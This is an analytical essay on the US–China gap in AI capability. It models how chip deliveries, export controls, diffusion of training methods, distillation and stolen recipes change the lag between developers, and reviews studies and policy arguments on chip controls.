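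Tuning models to popular benchmarks distorts the test in the same direction. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which correspond to gaps of 1.6-fold and 6.1-fold. The choice of tests alone changes the model's apparent efficiency by almost a factor of four, more than the difference between an R of 3.5 and an R of 10. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, so the eight-month figure deserves more trust. American companies also choose flattering benchmarks, but they usually set the records that define the frontier, so the effect on the measured lag is probably smaller.

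Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave it to selected customers. The wider public got Fable 5, which is probably a smaller related model, in June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the Epoch index and that, on current trends, Moonshot AI will reach that score 8.6 months after the April announcement and Zhipu AI 8.8 months after it. Counting from February would add about six weeks to each lag.

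This is a forecast of how long it takes to catch up with the best model, whereas the lags in the table measure the time since the leaders passed the follower's current score. The two are about equal when progress is steady. They differ here partly because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two sides' release delays affects the gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the American delay.

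Finally, the two developers may put different shares of their compute into training. A benchmark score depends on the compute used for that model, while an R of 10 covers all the compute the companies own or rent. Denain and Wu's figures, given earlier, put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's. With those shares, a tenfold ratio in total compute would become a ratio of 4.2 between training runs. A seven-month lag would then imply that the leader's methods are about 1.1 times as efficient, which would resolve the paradox without distillation as an explanation. With Zhipu AI's share of 12.3%, however, the training ratio would be 7.8, and the Chinese developer would still look 1.6 times as efficient as the leader.

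Moonshot AI may be an example of a company concentrating its compute, in this case on K3. From a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor, scaling01 infers that the American models K3 competes with, such as Opus 4.8, have around 1.5 trillion parameters, about half as many as K3. If so, Moonshot AI matched them partly by building a larger model.

Together, these distortions mostly make Chinese methods look better than they are. Correcting for them moves the R = 10 estimate toward a diffusion lag of a few months, roughly matching the lag estimated from the dates of published methods. The capability data are therefore compatible with a high chip share, but only after adjustments whose size nobody has measured.

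### A regression on 809 models

A different approach is to skip the lag and ask how well training compute predicts a model's score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The regression is

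ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ depends only on the release period and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and Mertens and colleagues call it the "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder specific to each model.

They estimated β at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other term by β shows how much compute it is worth:

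compute factor = 10^(term ÷ β)

For the last release period, δ is 0.69, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a late-2024 model. Spread evenly over the roughly 20 months between the two periods' midpoints, that is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual value for g. But the estimate of δ for the period in between is already 0.70. All of the measured progress came in the first step and none in the second, which is a reason not to read much into the annual rate.

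Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's to compute, which they summarized as 80–90%. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, and this growth alone would have raised the score by more than the observed increase.

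Compute explains 80–90% here because it varied so much, so the figure shouldn't be read as the chip share of the gap between America and China. With a 7.5-fold difference in methods, chips would account for 81% of the combined gap if compute differed 5,000-fold, but only 53% if it differed tenfold.

The developer terms are closer to what the split needs. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times. The published coefficients also imply factors of about 7 for Alibaba, 10 for OpenAI and 23 for the Chinese start-up 01.AI. The American companies do not consistently rank above the Chinese ones.

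OpenAI's advantage over the two best-known Chinese developers changes a lot with the choice of models:

| Models in the regression | OpenAI's efficiency relative to DeepSeek | OpenAI's efficiency relative to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| The 61 of those with the most compute | 4.2 | 24 |

At a compute ratio of 10, the factors in the first row would put the chip share at 60% if DeepSeek is the restricted developer and at 85% if Alibaba is. Neither number is reliable, because the standard error of OpenAI's term in the full regression is 0.69, which is larger than the difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

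Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. Even after an adjustment for release period, a company's 90th-percentile models got 41 times as much out of their compute as its 10th-percentile models. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold. Some of this must come from special-purpose models and some from noise in the data. Still, a single figure for a developer's efficiency looks rather artificial, and comparing one Chinese model with one American model could give almost any result.

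Several limits make the study a weak guide to December 2026. The data stop in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which have set all the current records. They studied mainly one benchmark and had to use rough compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for closed models. Their figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model from a company known for very large training runs. Compute remained the main driver at the frontier when they dropped the models with these estimates, but the 5,000-fold growth figure depends on including them.

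The developer term also includes the effect of teacher models. If a company distills a large model into a small one, the regression counts only the small model's training, so the teacher's contribution makes the company's methods look excellent. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Mertens and colleagues use as an example of efficiency, was cut down from a larger Nvidia model that also served as its teacher. The very high factors for Nvidia and Microsoft may therefore have little to do with skill at training from scratch. The same applies to any Chinese developer that learned from Claude or GPT. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, but their developer term doesn't separate the effect of secret methods from that of access to a good teacher.

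### Delayed releases in late 2026

Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI as saying early this year that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The remark deserves some weight because Tang has an interest in sounding competitive, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a shortage of chips or of methods.

Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One industry source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. The company hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new American rule on rented compute could push the release into early 2027 or later.

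Moonshot AI normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until the middle of 2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3.

If compute alone set Moonshot AI's pace, a doubling of the interval between its releases would mean that about half of its compute is abroad. The doubling would also lengthen the lag users experience. If the frontier moves steadily, a company that is five months behind on release day and releases a model every six months is eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is 11 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could be up to nine months.

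Limits on chips and on distillation tightened at the same time, so these delays don't prove that chips are the bottleneck. OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting Moonshot AI out of their models while the US government was closing off access to rented chips. Moonshot AI has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), which suggests that distillation provides more than a marginal benefit.

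The timing partly separates the effects of distillation and compute. Zhipu AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 during the chip rule's grace period for existing data centers, so the rule can explain little of the delay so far. The delay is evidence that access to distillation is limiting developers, but that evidence comes from a single anonymous source, and the delays blamed on the chip rule are still forecasts. If Chinese releases slip much further after February, when developers may lose their rented chips, the case that compute is the limit will be stronger.

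## Calculating what a chip infusion would close

A delivery that multiplies a restricted developer's compute by k divides the gap in effective compute by k. Whatever is left is the residual gap:

residual gap = R × g^(τ + a) ÷ k

R is the compute ratio before the delivery, g the leader's yearly progress in methods, τ the diffusion lag and a the absorption delay, both in years. The estimate takes five steps:

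1. Choose R for the purpose. It is about 10 for an average top Chinese developer, perhaps 3.5 for the best supplied, and about 8 for the whole country.
2. Choose g and τ for the same period and the same kinds of method.
3. Add the absorption delay for a forecast of the first months after the delivery, and leave it out for a date two years later.
4. Divide by k, counting the new chips over the same group of companies as R.
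5. Repeat with high and low inputs, and report the range.

With R = 10, g = 3 and no absorption delay, the leader starts about 17 times ahead if the lag is six months and 90 times ahead if it is 24 months.

| Infusion factor (k) | Gap left, 6-month lag | Share closed | Gap left, 24-month lag | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delivery) | 17.3 | 0% | 90 | 0% |
| 2 | 8.7 | 24% | 45 | 15% |
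| 5 | 3.5 | 56% | 18 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 81% | 9 | 51% |

A k-fold increase in compute closes a share of the gap equal to ln k divided by the logarithm of the starting gap, so each doubling closes the same share. A tenfold increase gives the recipient as many chips as the leader, but its older methods still leave it behind. It would need 1.7 times the leader's compute to make up for methods that are six months old, and nine times to make up for methods that are two years old.

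These figures are imprecise. With a three-month absorption delay, the gap left just after a tenfold delivery is 2.3 instead of 1.7. Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for R runs from 6 to 18. The method factor could plausibly be as low as 1.3, if methods improve twofold a year and take five months to learn and absorb, or as high as 5.2, if they improve threefold a year and take 18 months. The residual gap ranges from 0.8, which puts the recipient slightly ahead, when R and the method factor are both at their lowest, to 9.4 when both are at their highest. Both are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a reasonable range for the gap is about 1 to 6.

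### Why better methods make the same chips worth more

An infusion of 100,000 B300s is equivalent to about 58,000 of the leader's chips if the recipient's methods are six months old, and to about 11,000 if they are two years old. A developer gets more capability from each chip it receives when methods spread faster.

Stolen methods are also worth more to a developer with more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. A thief without them might still sell the recipe to someone better equipped. If an average top Chinese developer, with 130,000 B300-equivalents, cut its lag from 24 months to six by stealing methods, it would gain the equivalent of about 61,000 of the leader's chips. If a chip delivery had first raised its stock tenfold, the same theft would gain it the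 equivalent of about 610,000.

Stolen weights provide only a single model, so a country that expects a large chip delivery has more reason to collect recipes.

### The first two years after a delivery

Chips need a building, power and a network before they can be used. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled data center finances and found that the time it takes to get a center running had the largest effect, ahead of energy prices and taxes. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would need about 900 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in xAI's Colossus system. China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, which should help, but the chips would still need sites and connections.

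Suppose a tenfold delivery arrives all at once, with half of the new chips running after three months and all of them after six. The absorption delay starts at three months and falls to zero by the end of the year. The table shows two cases. In the first, the recipient's compute then grows as fast as the leader's. In the second, the recipient gets no more chips while the leader's compute doubles every year.

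| Months since delivery | New chips running | Gap if later supply keeps pace | Gap if no more chips arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | Half | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | All | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 12 | All | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 24 | All | 1.7 | 6.9 |

In the last column, the gap is smallest about half a year after the delivery and then widens again. The delivery still has a large effect, because without it the gap would be 69 after two years. But a single shipment doesn't produce lasting parity with a leader that keeps adding chips.

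The recipient's published models would improve later than the table suggests. Epoch AI's rough figure for a new training run is three months. If the team first spends months six to nine tuning its methods on the full cluster, its first full-scale model would appear about a year after the delivery. At the historical growth rate of 15-fold a year, the leader's effective compute nearly doubles during the training run. The leader's own models also take months to train, which offsets some of the delay. But anyone judging the delivery by benchmark scores after six months would probably conclude that it had done very little.

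Inference benefits sooner because the recipient can run its existing models on new chips once those chips have power. It can then serve more customers and free its older chips for experiments.

### Faster research for the recipient

So far the calculation has assumed that a bigger cluster doesn't help the recipient discover methods of its own. Parrack estimates that having about 3.5 times as much compute may let a leading American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. The gain is less than 3.5-fold because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

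The estimate also assumes "equal capability", meaning that both sides' AI researchers are equally good. They would not be equally good just after a chip delivery, so the recipient would gain less at first.

If the same relationship holds at other scales, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute (3.5^0.51 = 1.9). Doubling a developer's compute would then make its research 1.4 times as fast, a fivefold increase 2.3 times, and a tenfold increase 3.2 times. This extrapolates from one rough figure, so it supports only a guess about how the lag would change.

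A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 31% of the leader's speed. If it stays exactly six months behind, the other 69% of its progress must come from borrowing. If a chip delivery then multiplied its compute by ten, raising its own research to the leader's speed, and it kept borrowing as before, it would gain 0.69 months on the leader every month and close the six-month lag in just under nine months.

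The lag could not close much faster than that. The recipient would spend much of its research rediscovering methods it was about to borrow anyway, and it would have less to borrow as the lag shrank. If half of the extra research duplicated borrowed methods, closing the lag would take about 17 months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that compute rather than research labor limits progress in methods. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without more chips. According to the paper, its model stops being accurate if one begins. If research speed were proportional to compute, the recipient's own research would start at 10% of the leader's speed instead of 31%, and by the same calculation the lag would close in just under seven months instead of nine. The exact conversion from compute to research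 speed therefore matters less than how much of the new research duplicates the leader's.

Over a year or two, a large chip delivery could therefore also shrink the part of the gap that comes from methods. The 81% in the first table is an estimate of the direct effect only.

### How large real deliveries would be

A tenfold delivery to all five top Chinese developers would take about 5.9 million B300-equivalents. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that American companies would produce 6.9 million in 2026, so k = 10 would mean sending China most of a year's output. (IFP's unit gives less credit to older chips, so the comparison is rough.) The deliveries that governments have actually considered are much smaller:

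| Delivery | k | Gap left, from 17.3 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s to one average top developer | 1.03 | 16.8 | 1% |
| 75,000 H200s to one, the reported license cap | 1.2 | 14 | 7% |
| The 600,000 in Hong Kong, shared by all five | 1.4 | 13 | 11% |
| The 600,000 in Hong Kong, all to one | 2.8 | 6.1 | 37% |

IFP's Blackwell analysis covers the B30A, which has half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. The earlier ratio of 31 for new compute in 2026 assumes no exports and no smuggling. If smugglers diverted 4% of American chips, the ratio would be 11.7. With B30A sales, it would be about 4, assuming China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to make, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the most aggressive scenario, China would get 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

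The ratios of 31 and 4 cover only one year's new chips. Developers also have their older chips, so dividing 31 by 4, which gives nearly 8, overstates k. In the earlier example, where the stocks start the year at 8 to 1 and the American one doubles, China's stock grows from 1 unit to 1.26 without exports or smuggling, to 1.68 with smuggling only, and to 3 with the B30A. So k is 2.4 compared with perfect enforcement and 1.8 compared with the more realistic case of smuggling only. In the base case, that closes 20% to 31% of the gap.

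A second analysis, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), estimates the effect of unlimited H200 sales. They would cut the American advantage in new compute from 21x to between 4.0x and 1.3x, or from 49x to between 6.7x and 2.1x if American developers fully use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. H200 clusters cost about 50% more than B300 clusters for the same training performance, so IFP assumes that China gets only 70% as much compute for a given budget. The US government approved H200 sales soon afterwards, but with quantity limits that this scenario doesn't include.

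Both analyses count only compute, so they in effect assume that Chinese and American developers have equally good methods. According to the Blackwell analysis, DeepSeek had shown it could match its American competitors' efficiency. If Chinese developers are instead six months behind in methods, American developers could still do about 1.6 times as much with their new chips, even if Chinese developers had 1.1 times as much new compute.

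The same calculation works for losses of compute. Losing all rented foreign compute would raise the national ratio from 8 to about 11, which is a k of 0.73, and would widen the national gap from 14 to 19. Chinese developers may already be losing some of this compute. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They also describe a remaining loophole that lets a Chinese company legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Any k for a new delivery depends on the starting stock, so it will be uncertain until it is clear how much compute Chinese developers have lost.

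### Common errors

Counting distillation as diffusion overstates how much of the gap a chip delivery would close. At 15-fold growth a year, a seven-month capability lag is a 4.9-fold gap, so five times the chips would seem to be enough. But if distillation had been cutting the restricted developer's compute needs by a factor of three, its gap without distillation would be nearly 15-fold, and five times the chips would leave it threefold behind. The developer could also lose that saving. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American companies and the US government clamping down at the same time on the tactics Chinese developers have relied on.

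Mixing national and company ratios is an equally easy mistake. Suppose a delivery doubles the total compute of the top five Chinese developers. Shared equally, it leaves each of them 8.7-fold behind. If one average developer gets all of it, that developer's k is 6 and its gap falls to 2.9. Dividing Parrack's national ratio of 9 by that company's k of 6 would give 1.5, although the true national ratio would still be at least 4.5. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, because China needs only one laboratory that can match the American ones. That is right for forecasting the best Chinese model, but the national total is a better guide to how many AI systems China could run across its economy.

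The lag will change after a chip delivery, shrinking if research speeds up and growing if secrecy tightens. The leader's pace could also change. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing American AI development for safety reasons and argues that this would slow China too, since its companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If the lag stayed at six months, a drop in the leader's pace, g, from 3 to 2 would cut the method factor from 1.7 to 1.4.

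The length of a residual gap in months also depends on the growth rate used to convert it. The 1.7-fold gap after a tenfold delivery equals six months of progress in methods alone, 2.4 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 1.7 months if it grows 50-fold. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories lead by six to nine months with about seven times the compute. At 15-fold growth, that lead equals a gap of 3.9- to 7.6-fold, so the compute advantage alone could account for nearly all of it. At 50-fold growth, the gap is 7- to 19-fold, so the trailing laboratories could also have a sizable disadvantage in methods. Any such conversion assumes that capability will keep responding to effective compute as it has so far.

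### The arguments over chip controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for strict controls because better methods multiply compute but can't replace it. Finding those methods also takes compute, it argues, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in methods. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens the controls and stops distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends.

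The formula supports the claim that methods multiply compute, but the claim that the advantage compounds holds only while the methods stay private. If everything the leader discovers reaches its competitors in six months, its lead in methods cannot exceed six months of progress. With that delay, even if extra compute raised g from 3 to 10, the method factor would be only 3.2.

A 12-month lead is within reach on these numbers. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. With a six-month lag and 15-fold annual growth, that ratio gives a lead of 13 months. A 24-month lead is a 225-fold gap, which would require a compute ratio of 130 with the same lag. If the ratio were 11, methods would have to stay secret for more than two and a half years.

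Faster diffusion strengthens the case for chip controls for someone who mainly fears a near-equal rival, but not for someone who cares equally about each halving of the gap. A delivery that multiplies the recipient's compute by ten cuts the gap to a tenth of its size however fast methods spread. If methods take six months to spread, that brings the recipient close to parity. If they take 24 months, the recipient is still behind by a factor of nine.

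Critics reply that shortages make developers more inventive, a view compatible with supporting controls. Harithas expects China to look for breakthroughs in compute-efficient algorithms that would make the controls less relevant. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that constraints on the industry, together with government policy, are driving Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

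To make up for a tenfold shortage of compute through efficiency, the restricted developer would need methods that stay ten times as efficient as the leader's. Fast diffusion makes this harder, because the leader copies too. If the leader needs six months to adopt a Chinese method, keeping a tenfold advantage would require Chinese methods to improve 100-fold a year. Epoch AI grants that developers short of compute may take more risks on radical ideas, while developers with huge training runs prefer proven recipes. But it notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. The efficiency argument is stronger for methods that the leader can't easily use, such as software written for Huawei's chips.

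Another objection is that controls help Huawei by removing its foreign competition, so selling American chips would slow China's own industry. IFP answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. IFP expected all Chinese companies to produce about 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, while B30A sales in its conservative scenario would have added about 1.1 million. Even if those sales had shut down every Chinese production line, China would have ended the year with far more compute than without them.

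The objection is stronger over several years. IFP quotes a SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would raise its output of processor dies for Huawei 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. If China's total output of AI chips grew that fast every year, it would pass 1.1 million B300-equivalents in 2028. That is optimistic, because China also lacks the special memory these chips need, and the AI Futures Project expects SMIC's chips to be expensive and behind the frontier through 2027 and 2028. But if exports could slow such growth, China might eventually lose more compute than the exports supplied.

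IFP doubts that exports would have this effect, since Beijing can keep up demand for Chinese chips by restricting imports. Beijing has done so with the H200, which supports IFP's claim that sales won't do much to slow Huawei but counts against its prediction that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers. If Beijing keeps these restrictions, they will limit k more than the American license terms do.

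Others would put more effort into protecting methods. Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its compute, but calls its lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight through distillation or theft. Parrack proposes slowing frontier research, partly to gain time to secure the laboratories. In the base case, extending the lag from six months to 12 would widen the gap by a factor of 1.7, enough to offset a delivery of nearly 480,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.2 million H200s, to the top five Chinese developers. Even rather modest success at keeping secrets would therefore offset twice the stockpile in Hong Kong, if the companies can achieve it for methods that competitors can't see or rediscover.
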